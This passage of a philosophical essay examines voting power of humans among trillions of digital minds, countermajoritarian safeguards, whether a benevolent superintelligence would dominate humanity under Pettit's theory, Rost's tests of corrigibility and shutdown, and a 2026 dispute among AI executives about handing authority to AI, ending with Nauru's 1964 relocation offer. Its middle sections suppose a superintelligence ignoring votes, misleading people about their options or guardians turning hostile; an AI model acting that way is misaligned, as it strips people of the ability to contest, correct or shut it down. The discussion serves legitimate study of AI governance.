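| Copies in each family | Number of families | Typical digital margin | Chance that the human bloc decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁶ | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | nearly 100% |
| 10 million | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 68% |
| 1 billion | 10⁴ | 10¹¹ | 8% |

Humans would have a political interest in variety among digital minds. If the whole digital population came from ten thousand popular models, with a billion copies of each, human votes would rarely matter, even if no one had planned this.

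The usual way to measure a voter's influence is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, define it as the probability that a voter casts a decisive vote if all the others vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side. A vote is decisive if the result would have been different had that voter chosen otherwise. With *n* voters, the probability is about

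√(2 / (π*n*)).

In an electorate of ten trillion, that is roughly one in four million for each voter, human or digital.

Humans could gain voting power by holding a vote among themselves and then all backing the winner. Each human would have about one chance in 125,000 of swinging the human vote, and the human bloc would almost always decide the election if each digital mind voted by coin toss. Each human would then have about 32 times as much power as when humans vote separately. But if the digital minds also formed a bloc, the human bloc would have no power.

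The measure depends only on the voting rule, so it cannot show whether a group keeps losing. A group without power can still get the results it wants by luck, because other voters happen to want the same things. If most digital minds valued forests as much as humans do, humans would get the forest policy they wanted at every election, even if none of them voted. Humans would become a persistent minority only if they were outnumbered and also disagreed with the digital majority on most questions.

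### Is a persistent minority less powerful?

Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that majority rule can treat people unequally even when all votes have the same weight. People have what Abizadeh calls the power of numbers when many others are disposed to act as they do, even if they don't control those others. A digital voter with billions of like-minded peers would have this power, and a human would not. Abizadeh concludes that political equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism.

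Measuring this kind of power requires giving some credit to votes that are not decisive. If six people could push a car uphill and ten do, no one person's effort is necessary, but each of the ten helps move the car. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) gives such votes partial credit. When three voters all vote the same way under majority rule, none of them is decisive, but each has an efficacy of two-thirds.

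Ingham and Kolodny doubt that partial credit can explain what is wrong with being in a persistent minority. In their example, 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. No individual vote is decisive. A black voter who switched sides would join the winners and earn almost the same partial credit as a white voter. Abizadeh can find a difference in power only by claiming that if one white voter had voted against white supremacy, the others would have too, because whatever changed his mind would have changed theirs.

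Ingham and Kolodny reply with the example of Jones, who prays for rain only when he has seen rain in the forecast. If he had prayed on a dry day, there would have been rain in the forecast, so it would probably have rained, and by that reasoning Jones controls the weather. They argue that to find out what someone has the power to do, we should hold the past fixed and change only the person's choice.

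This is convincing for ordinary voters in a secret ballot, but exact copies are a harder case. If a billion copies receive the same information and run the same computation, they will all reach the same decision unless something goes wrong. Some decision theorists would say that each copy's choice settles what all of them do. On that view, digital voters may really gain power from their numbers, even if human voters only seem to.

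A second example shows that people can lose often and still be powerful. In a group of five voters, voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5. Voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 in, say, 30 percent of votes and against her in the rest. Voter 1 loses 70 percent of the time, but whenever she wins, she wins by three to two and her vote is decisive. Voter 5 wins 70 percent of the time, but always by four to one, so his vote is never decisive. Ingham and Kolodny show that voter 1 has more power than voter 5 even when votes earn partial credit. Humans could be in voter 1's position if digital minds regularly split almost evenly, but the split would have to be closer than 50.05 to 49.95.

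Ingham and Kolodny mention three possible explanations for the complaint besides individual power: the minority never gets what it wants, the laws that result oppress it, or it has less power as a group. Power as a group seems the most relevant to political voice. In an electorate of ten trillion, no individual, human or digital, has a real chance of influencing the result. But in the election with a 51 to 49 lean, digital minds could change the result by acting together, and humans could not.

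Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, thinks majority rule can remedy the problem. Everyone has several identities, so if a state holds frequent referendums, nobody will lose every time. This might help humans on questions that divide digital minds. A human farmer could find many digital allies in a vote on preserving old landscapes. It would help much less on questions that divide those with bodies from those without, such as how much sunlight should reach the Earth. Even where humans won more often, their own votes would seldom decide the result.

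### Seats, weights and vetoes

Political scientists call rules that limit electoral majorities countermajoritarian. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes the rules that liberal democracy needs from those that subvert it. Four devices could give humans more influence than their numbers would, though some would disadvantage the majority far more than others.

Reserved seats guarantee a group some members in the legislature. New Zealand has had separate Māori electorates since the 1860s and now has seven. These members can question ministers, speak in debates and bargain when the other parties are evenly matched. But the majority gives up only a few seats and can still win every vote. *Justification of Galston's liberal pluralism* argues that a few seats without a veto would give Aboriginal Australians little security. Reserved seats would likewise let humans be heard in the legislature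 without giving them much protection.

Degressive proportionality gives larger populations more seats, but fewer seats per person. In the European Parliament, which uses this system, Germany has 96 of the 720 seats and Malta has 6, the minimum. That is one seat for about 870,000 Germans and one for about 95,000 Maltese, so a Maltese resident has roughly nine times as much representation as a German resident.

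Malta has about 0.13 percent of the European Union's population, close to the human share of 0.1 percent in the election above. It holds 0.8 percent of the seats in the European Parliament. If humans were overrepresented by the same factor, they would have about five seats in a parliament of 720. They could send members to several committees, but could not stop a bill that the other 715 members supported.

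A double majority rule requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, most laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In 2020, 50.7 percent of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

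Requiring every law to win a majority of humans and a majority of digital minds would give humans real power. By the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, each human would be about 32 times as powerful as each digital mind. This would seriously disadvantage digital minds, since five billion humans could block a law that all ten trillion of them wanted. The rule also favours existing arrangements, so it could stop digital minds from taking the human allotment by law, but also from abolishing their own servitude.

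A group veto lets a group's representatives block legislation. In the upper chamber of Bosnia and Herzegovina's parliament, Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs have five delegates each. If most of one group's delegates declare that a bill threatens their people's vital interest, the bill needs a majority in all three groups. This protects each people strongly, but it can cause deadlock, and a group can hold up a useful law until the others make concessions. The system also leaves out people who belong to none of the three groups, such as Jews and Roma, who cannot sit in the chamber. Someone who is partly biological and partly digital could have the same difficulty in a parliament of humans and digital minds.

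A narrower veto restricts the majority less. Slovenia's Italian and Hungarian minorities each elect one of the 90 members of the National Assembly, and laws that concern only those minorities' rights need their representatives' consent. Humans might have a similar veto over laws about human schools or towns. But a law about power stations in orbit affects everyone, so a veto limited to human affairs would not cover it.

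*Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts that democracy needs some countermajoritarian institutions to protect rights and the democratic process, but it objects to designs that regularly let partisan minorities thwart or rule over majorities. By that standard, a human veto over the seizure of human homes is easier to defend than a human veto over the whole budget. Either veto would need to be entrenched so that digital minds could not repeal it without human consent.

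May's theorem (1952) lends some support to the view that these departures from majority rule deny voters equal treatment. It shows that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to any change in the votes. But *Equitable Voting Rules* (2019) shows that a tiny part of the population can win under rules that meet a somewhat weaker standard of equal treatment, which requires that all voters have equivalent roles.

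For example, 7.6 trillion voters could be divided into groups of three, with each group's majority choice counting as one vote in a larger group of three, and so on through 27 levels. A side needs two of the three votes at each level, so about 134 million voters in the right groups could win. Every voter has the same role, but the result depends heavily on how voters are grouped. If humans were one voter in a thousand and were grouped at random, they would hardly ever have a majority even in a group of three. Someone would have to arrange the groups in their favour, which would again raise the question of why humans deserve that favour.

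### Equal claims to a vote

Digital minds may want everything that humans want from politics. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and economic rules she has no part in making. She cannot vote, own property or freely make contracts, and her makers do not let her develop political views because they want a product that offends nobody. If a human in her position would have a complaint, it is hard to see why Emma would not.

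Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles that make the complaint more precise. Under both, beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination applies when they differ only in what they are made of, and the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies when they differ only in how they came into existence.

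Together they make it harder to justify any privilege for humans as such. To give humans half the voting weight in the election above, a state would have to count each digital vote as a thousandth of a human one. A woman who moved her mind onto a computer would then lose 99.9 percent of her vote, though she had the same memories and opinions. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

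At independence in 1980, Zimbabwe's constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in its lower house for the white minority, about 3 percent of the population, which had ruled the country until shortly before. The seats may have made a peaceful settlement easier to reach, but they also gave extra power to people who had long denied it to others. Parliament abolished them in 1987. If humans had owned digital minds and then asked for reserved seats, those minds would see them as much like Zimbabwe's white minority.

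Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a lack of consciousness may not rule out a digital mind's claim to a vote. They start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which full membership of society depends on the ability to have a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. Neither requires feeling, they argue, so an AI without any experiences could in principle be a person. They do not think that current systems have these abilities. But they object to making citizenship depend on a test of inner experience, partly because the test would insult anyone who had to take it, and because humans could not prove their own experience to every reasonable sceptic either.

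The problem remains even if we don't know whether digital minds are persons. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, considers AIs whose personhood is uncertain in this way. If we give them full rights, we risk sacrificing real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, and if we refuse, we risk doing them terrible wrong. In an election, both risks grow with the number of AIs. If we mistakenly gave ten trillion of them the vote, humans could lose everything they own, but mistakenly refusing them could be the largest denial of rights in history.

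Defenders of special rules for humans can reply that beings with the same moral status need not receive the same treatment in every respect, as Bostrom and Shulman point out. Parents may do more for their own children than for other people's, and a hospital may give scarce treatment to the patient who will benefit more. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject identical treatment, because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same person over time, what they need to go on existing and why they cooperate. These differences are a good reason to have different rules about copying, but a weaker reason to give a digital mind less say over laws that bind it as much as anyone else.

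Humans might instead appeal to special ties, since states already favour their own citizens over foreigners with equal needs. But Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could work as our advisers, administrators and assistants, and that we may be closer to them than to human strangers in distant countries. Appealing to bargaining power is even riskier for humans, because the same argument will justify privileges for digital minds once they become stronger.

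Digital minds that humans designed to want the arrangement would have no grievance against it. Shulman and Bostrom, who suggest creating a majority of such minds, compare this with genetically engineering children to hold chosen opinions. Many people would find that disturbing even if the opinions were good. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, but a programmer has to choose some motives for an AI. An engineered child might also have buried conflicting desires, while a digital mind might not.

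These replies make the practice easier to defend, but the political objection remains. Bostrom and Shulman think society must regulate the mass production of support, and making trillions of voters who reliably favour human privileges is an example of it. Humans could hardly forbid Robo-Elon to do this while doing it themselves.

A more promising reply is to judge each measure by whether we would accept it among non-digital minds in similar circumstances, a test that Shulman and Bostrom propose. Vote-sharing passes fairly easily, since it could apply to anyone who makes copies. A rule that counts a human vote as a thousand digital votes fails, because few people would accept such a ratio between two human groups. Protection for small peoples seems to pass. Malta has extra seats because it is small, and a small community of digital minds could claim extra seats for the same reason.

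Separate jurisdictions might also be justifiable to digital minds. Humans could govern the Earth, for example, while digital minds governed themselves elsewhere with full political rights. A digital mind could visit or work on Earth without having a vote there, as many foreign residents do now. This would be harder to justify to digital minds who had come into existence on Earth and had never lived anywhere else.

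If small peoples deserve protection, however, humans would not be the only ones to receive it. Ten trillion digital minds could form a thousand peoples, each as numerous as humanity and each with its own way of life. They would have as good a claim to a veto as humans do. If all 1,001 peoples had to approve every shared decision, and each had an independent 99 percent chance of approving a given proposal, the chance that it passed would be

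0.99¹⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Vetoes limited to each people's own affairs would avoid this deadlock. Decisions about the Sun would then go to a vote in which humans were one people among 1,001.

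## Living under a benevolent superintelligence

Voting rules protect people only if whoever holds power obeys the result. A superintelligence, a mind far better than any human in nearly every field, might be able to ignore any vote it disliked. Many researchers therefore hope to build one that looks after humans because it wants to. Under such a ruler, humans' share of resources could be perfectly safe, and humans might get their way in most other matters too.

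Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that living under a superintelligence would be a disaster even if it were benevolent. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow objects to our being kept as pets at all, while most people who take the remark seriously worry that we won't be lucky.

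### Pettit's theory of domination

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who calls it republican because it goes back to the Roman republic. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it

1. is able to interfere,
2. can do so arbitrarily, and
3. can do so in choices that are open to the other.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with another (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking freely, choosing where to live and managing one's own affairs.

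Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when nobody checks it, even if its holder is not capricious. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. She does not dominate him when she makes him wait, because she is interfering on his terms. But if she makes him wait because she has decided that it is good for him, she does dominate him, even if she is right.

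*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) applies the theory to slavery in the American South and to marriage in the nineteenth century. Some masters and husbands were kind and had no wish to interfere. Their slaves and wives were better off than those of cruel men, but they could do as they liked only while the man remained well disposed. To be free, they needed protection that would work even if he changed, however unlikely that was.

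Governments also interfere with people, through taxes and the criminal law. Pettit thinks that a government can do this without dominating anyone if people can contest its decisions more or less effectively. Sparrow describes such power as "hostage to reason", meaning that the government must both justify itself in terms that citizens accept and lose power if it fails to. The final check is that citizens can overthrow it.

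Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough guide to how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look others in the eye with no good reason to fear those others' power to interfere, or to defer to them because of it. The test concerns reasons, not feelings, so a defiant slave still fails and a timid citizen may pass. It doesn't require perfect protection. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, may be enough to restrain the rich. A superintelligence might not care if humans ostracized it, though it might care what other digital minds thought of it.

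### Kindness and money

Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly superintelligence might avoid being a master. It might interfere only when this was good for us, but a benevolent dictator may do the same and still be a dictator. It might instead ask what we wanted and carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but a government can dismiss civil servants who ignore its instructions, whereas people worry about superintelligence precisely because they might be unable to dismiss it.

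A generous share of resources would not free humans from the superintelligence's power. They would keep their share only as long as the superintelligence allowed it, and they would be like a rich family whose neighbour could overrule its decisions. A larger share may even give the superintelligence more to interfere with, since people with spaceships and thousand-year lives have more choices that could be taken away.

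Money frees people from some masters. A worker with savings can leave a bullying employer, and Hamilton (2025) notes in *Digital Domination* that republican ideas have been used to argue for a universal basic income. But savings help because the worker has somewhere else to go. If a superintelligence controlled every region humans could reach, people could not leave, however rich they were.

Sparrow expects this dependence to affect daily life. Cats and dogs work to please us so that we will feed them, and humans might likewise pander to a machine for fear that it would turn against them. Making plans would be harder if people had to guess how their superiors would react. He allows that we might in some circumstances be right to agree to become a machine's pets, but thinks we should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility,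 we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

That conclusion depends on a comparison he does not make in detail. Many people already live under governments they cannot contest. Someone who exchanged a brutal dictatorship for a kindly superintelligence would still have a master, but might reasonably prefer the new one. People who now have a working democracy would lose freedom in the same change.

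### Would God be our master too?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses air travel to explain why so much depends on whether Sparrow is right. Most of us accept a small risk of a plane crash because we will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were being hijacked and released after a few traumatic days, we would refuse to board without needing to know the odds. Likewise, if life under a friendly superintelligence is itself bad, we can reject the project without estimating the risk of extinction.

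Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the machine with God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. God would dominate us.
4. So we should not want God to exist.

He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational influence would tempt it to do anything else. Sparrow's reasons still seem to apply to it. We would not control God's interference, even though it would serve only good ends. We could not overthrow God, even if God listened to us, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

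Some people will accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. Someone who would welcome God has to reject a premise, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. He imagines two futures in which new technology makes humans so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilization that might one day threaten their luxuries. In the first, a friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although the superintelligence dominates humanity.

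Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as we can be while leaving room for someone to stop us for the right reasons. As a more familiar example, he cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents will always have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would also destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Gheaus still wants the least dominating arrangement compatible with good care.

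The story about the aliens makes a persuasive case for stopping humans from committing atrocities, but a weaker case for an unchecked ruler. A court with judges and soldiers from every civilization could stop the same attack, and humans could appeal to it and help run it. Luck could reply that such a court might be too weak or too slow. If so, we have a reason to accept domination to prevent something worse, and Sparrow, who admits that such circumstances may exist, need not disagree. The comparison with parents is limited because children grow up. Luck says he is not arguing that adults are like children in this respect.

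Luck does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. Unlike God, who is good by definition in his example, an AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded in making it so.

### Is anyone free on this theory?

Simpson raises a more general problem. If unchecked power makes others unfree even when it is very unlikely to be used, then nobody can be free, because any of us could fall victim to a large enough group of people.

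Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can control him alone, though any two can together. In the first case, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave seems to be at the mercy of those two, since either could change her mind and join the first. In the second case, all three are kind, so two would have to change their minds before they could interfere. Simpson argues that the slave still does what he wants only with their joint permission.

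Suppose each kind master has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile in a given year, independently of the others. The slave's yearly risk with one hostile master is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 percent.

When all three are kind, the risk that at least two turn is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent.

The slave is about 67 times safer with three kind masters than with one. But Pettit says a single kind master takes away a slave's freedom no matter how unlikely he is to interfere. Simpson argues that if probability is irrelevant with one master, it should be irrelevant with three, or with a village. He gives the example of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who draws water from a shared well. Even if every villager has sincerely given up the caste system, only their convictions prevent them from attacking him together.

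The same problem arises for democracy. Citizens need enough collective power to resist their government, or it will dominate them. But that much power also lets them crush any individual citizen. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit reply by distinguishing several kinds of group. Shoppers affect prices without a common plan, so they are a multitude. People who organize a boycott act as a team for a limited purpose. A corporation can form judgments and pursue aims over time, as a single agent does. Only existing agents and teams can dominate anyone. In his 2026 paper, Pettit separates what it is possible *for* an existing agent to do from the possibility *that* such an agent will form. A kind master can interfere as soon as he chooses, whereas a crowd of strangers would first have to become a group able to act.

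Pettit adds that agents must know about their power for it to count as domination. For example, the racist customers of a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would support him if he told the newcomer to leave. If each is hostile but doesn't know what the others think, the newcomer is in danger but not yet dominated. This answers Simpson, but it has the drawback that a person's freedom can depend on what strangers know about one another.

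On either side of this dispute, a superintelligence would dominate humans. Even Pettit's narrower account implies this, because a superintelligence would be one existing agent, well aware of its power. A large and varied population of digital minds is a harder case. Ten trillion strangers with no common plan would be a multitude, and humans among them might be as free as the citizens of a large country. But a billion copies of one mind could each be fairly sure of the others' support, much like the customers in the café.

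Simpson's view is more favorable to defenders of friendly AI. If we always depend to some extent on other people's goodwill, then depending on a machine's is not wholly new. The difference is that a superintelligence could withdraw its goodwill on its own, whereas human conspirators have to recruit others, who may refuse or warn the victim.

### Power or inferiority

Niko Kolodny doubts that exposure to someone's power explains what is wrong with slavery. According to Pettit's account of Kolodny's 2023 book, the real complaint is about being subordinate to another person, as in a caste system. People can be subordinate because someone has power over them, because they have less influence over third parties, or because others give them less respect for no good reason. The inequality must also show in the relationship, with the stronger person using the power or approving of having it, or the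 weaker person submitting to it. Such inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

Kolodny objects that republicans worry too much about what might happen in other possible worlds. Pettit replies that a master's power is a fact about the actual world. Two prisoners may both sit still all day, but only the one whose cell is unlocked could walk out.

On Kolodny's view, a superintelligence that never used its power, and took no satisfaction in it, might not subordinate anyone. It might not even be the kind of thing that can, because he thinks that only natural persons can stand above or below one another, and that ranking an individual below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. An impersonal system that ran the world might then be no more our superior than a tax office is. But digital people who despised humans could make humans inferior even while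 leaving human territory alone.

Both complaints are real, and humans could have either without the other. But inferiority does not cover every case that matters. Suppose a woman learns at eighty that a hidden machine could have overruled every important decision of her life but never did. Nobody looked down on her, and she submitted to nothing. Pettit's theory explains why she might still feel that her life had not been entirely her own.

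### Guardians who want to protect us

Shulman and Bostrom would create a digital majority to uphold the settlement. That majority would design later generations to want the same, and would stop any hostile digital mind that tried to seize the resources allotted to humans.

Digital guardians might free humans from a hostile mind. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans disagree about who has to control a powerful agent. Some think the person at risk must control it, directly or indirectly. Others also accept control by that person's allies or by well-designed laws. Digital guardians could be such allies, but humans would then depend on a team with a shared aim and far more power than the people in its care. Citizens who rely on a state to protect them from one another face the same problem, and they respond by keeping control of the state.

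Perhaps humans would not need control if the guardians were incapable of turning on them. Sparrow distinguishes a machine that never *would* act against us from one that never *could*. Under the first, we would still be unfree, because it could act against us if it wanted to. Pettit makes a similar distinction for people. As Simpson reports, he holds that moral convictions are not enough, because people can act against them. A restraint inside someone's mind counts only if it makes them unable to act, as a paralysing fear of dogs would make someone unable to set a dog on you.

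Sparrow doubts that a mind with such fixed limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Luck replies convincingly that most of us could not form a wish to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. Sparrow's other doubts are more serious. It may be impossible to install such limits in a superintelligence, and even if somebody did, the machine's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from ours. A guardian unable to let humans come to harm might, for instance, stop them from climbing mountains.

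Having many guardians reduces the risk only if they fail independently. If there are trillions of guardians and each has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming hostile in a given century, a hostile majority will practically never form. But if they all share one design, and that design has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that turns them hostile together, the risk is 1 percent however many there are, the same as with a single master of that design.

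It also matters who designs the guardians. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate people because they have no wills of their own. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm may pass on the will of its creators, and that people therefore need equal influence over whoever is in charge of it. If the guardians could never depart from their instructions, they would not dominate anyone themselves, but the company or government that wrote the instructions would hold the power. The guardians would hold it only if they could revise their instructions.

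The makers also have obligations to the minds they make. Shulman and Bostrom suggest instilling respect for humans with a "light touch", so that it causes no inner conflict and does not interfere with the digital minds' other activities. This would be kinder than giving them something like a phobia. But a mind might revise a mild preference or give more weight to others, so this approach gives humans less of the security that Pettit's theory requires.

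How serious this conflict is depends on what the guardians must protect. A mind that cannot want to murder people has lost little, as most decent humans would agree, but one that cannot question why humans should keep 0.01 percent of all resources, or have special legal privileges, cannot think freely about politics. It would also matter whether the designer kept control afterwards. Choosing a new mind's motives does not override any earlier choice it made, because it did not exist before. But a designer that can rewrite those motives whenever it likes dominates the mind by Pettit's definition.

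### Six tests of authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether a constitution could bind a superintelligence that had only a limited job, such as monitoring treaty compliance. Human institutions would keep all other powers, could suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and would have to renew it regularly. Rost assumes the superintelligence is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them.

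| Test | Question | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalize it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure, needs new theory |
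| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure, better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure, better design might help |

A structural failure is one that would persist however engineers built the system. Better institutions might remedy two such failures. Several superintelligences that checked one another could reduce the danger of relying on a single machine, and independent judges could enforce limits on what a superintelligence may do. But legislatures that saw how well it performed would constantly have good reasons to loosen those limits. Each transfer of power might be democratic and sensible, but together they could leave elected bodies with very little power.

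Rost thinks non-domination is a harder problem because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. When a central bank performs badly, legislators can see that inflation is off target, question the governor and change the bank's mandate. The usual republican remedy for domination is this kind of reform. But if domination comes from the permanent gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence, no change of mandate or personnel will remove it. A legal right to overrule the machine is little use to people who cannot tell when to use that right or make the machine obey. Pettit's theory does not explain what contesting a decision would mean in that situation.

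The gap also weakens several safeguards at once, because people's ability to understand a superintelligence's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions would all depend on the same capacity for independent judgment. If they lost this capacity, the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together. A central bank, by contrast, may be secretive but still answer to a legislature.

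A critic could say that Rost's result was inevitable, since he applied tests designed for human government to something that by definition isn't human. He replies that existing institutions, from central banks to the European Commission, get varied results on the tests. That shows that not everything fails them, but not that they suit a ruler of a different kind. His better reply is that for each failure we should ask whether the fault lies with the machine or with the theory.

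The gap in ability may also matter less than he suggests. Checking a completed crossword is much easier than solving one, and people can sometimes check the work of a mind they could not match. Greater intelligence also does not guarantee greater power. If engineers could build a shutdown mechanism that a superintelligence could not defeat, humans would have some control over a mind they did not understand. Rost treats shutdown as a technical problem that might have a solution, so domination would not obviously follow from the gap alone. But a shutdown mechanism works best against an obvious tyrant. A ruler that misled people about their options would already be interfering with them, in Pettit's sense, and they might never know they had a reason to shut it down.

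### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to think that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Their reasoning resembled the argument for self-driving cars that once a machine demonstrably saves more lives than a human in the same job, it seems irrational or even wrong to keep the human in charge.

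Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

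Executives at rival companies defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, an article for Newsweek, that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was less hopeful and repeated his old prediction that humans would become "like pet Labradors".

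Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. He called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, which he said people should reject even if it makes decisions more efficiently. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks.

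Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

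On the central question, the executives' public positions were close together. None of those who defended human control proposed to stop automating work, and Amodei rejected government by AI, which he distinguished from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction fits Pettit's theory quite well. Letting a machine choose her treatment does not give a patient a master, provided that she can refuse the treatment or go elsewhere.

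The distinction is harder to maintain for a whole society. Hospitals, courts and armies could each give a machine more tasks for good reasons, until nobody could do the work without it. Citizens would still have the legal right to take the tasks back, but many people might die if they did. Human control also doesn't fully address the worry about domination, since a machine that obeys one company or one president gives that company or president power over everyone else.

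Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on the basis of human values. If voters could change the rules and replace the systems, the machines would be acting on their behalf. Otherwise, each person's income would depend on a machine's assessment of them, and they would have good reason to act in ways it rewards.

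## Nauru refuses a new island in 1964

Small peoples have had to choose between governing themselves and living comfortably under richer neighbours, though no people has yet faced a similar choice with machines. In 1964 the people of Nauru, a Pacific island of about eight square miles, turned down an offer of land, housing and Australian citizenship, mainly because it did not include the powers of a separate nation.

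Nauru was then a trust territory, governed by outside powers under United Nations supervision until its people could govern themselves. Australia ran it on behalf of Britain, New Zealand and itself. The United Nations' *Report on Nauru* (1965), by four diplomats who visited that April, puts the population at 4,914, of whom 2,661 were Nauruans. The Nauruans paid no taxes, medical treatment was free and there was almost no poverty.

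All of this depended on phosphate, a rock used to make fertilizer. The three governments mined it through a joint body, the British Phosphate Commissioners. The phosphate lay between pillars of coral, which the miners left standing in ground where little would grow. At the 1964 rate of mining, the deposits would last another 33 years, and by then about four-fifths of the island would be ruined.

### What Australia offered

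Before the Second World War, the Nauruans themselves had raised the idea of moving. In 1960 the three governments each offered to take them in as citizens. The Nauru Local Government Council, which all adults elected, refused because the plan would not keep them together as a people. The search then turned to islands off the coast of Queensland. The Council preferred Fraser Island, which is six miles from the mainland at its nearest point, but also found Curtis Island acceptable.

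Under the plan for Curtis Island, the Nauruans would own the whole island freehold. The three governments would pay for houses, electricity, water and sewerage, and would set up farms, fisheries and other businesses. The estimated cost was 10 million Australian pounds, or

£10,000,000 / 2,661 ≈ £3,758

for each Nauruan. The basic wage for a man on Nauru was about £501 a year, so this was seven and a half years' wages per person, or thirty years' wages for a family of four. UNSW's *How the entire nation of Nauru almost moved to Queensland* (2016) gives the total as about A$274 million in the money of 2016, which is roughly A$103,000 each. The Nauruans would have received it as land, buildings and services, not as cash.

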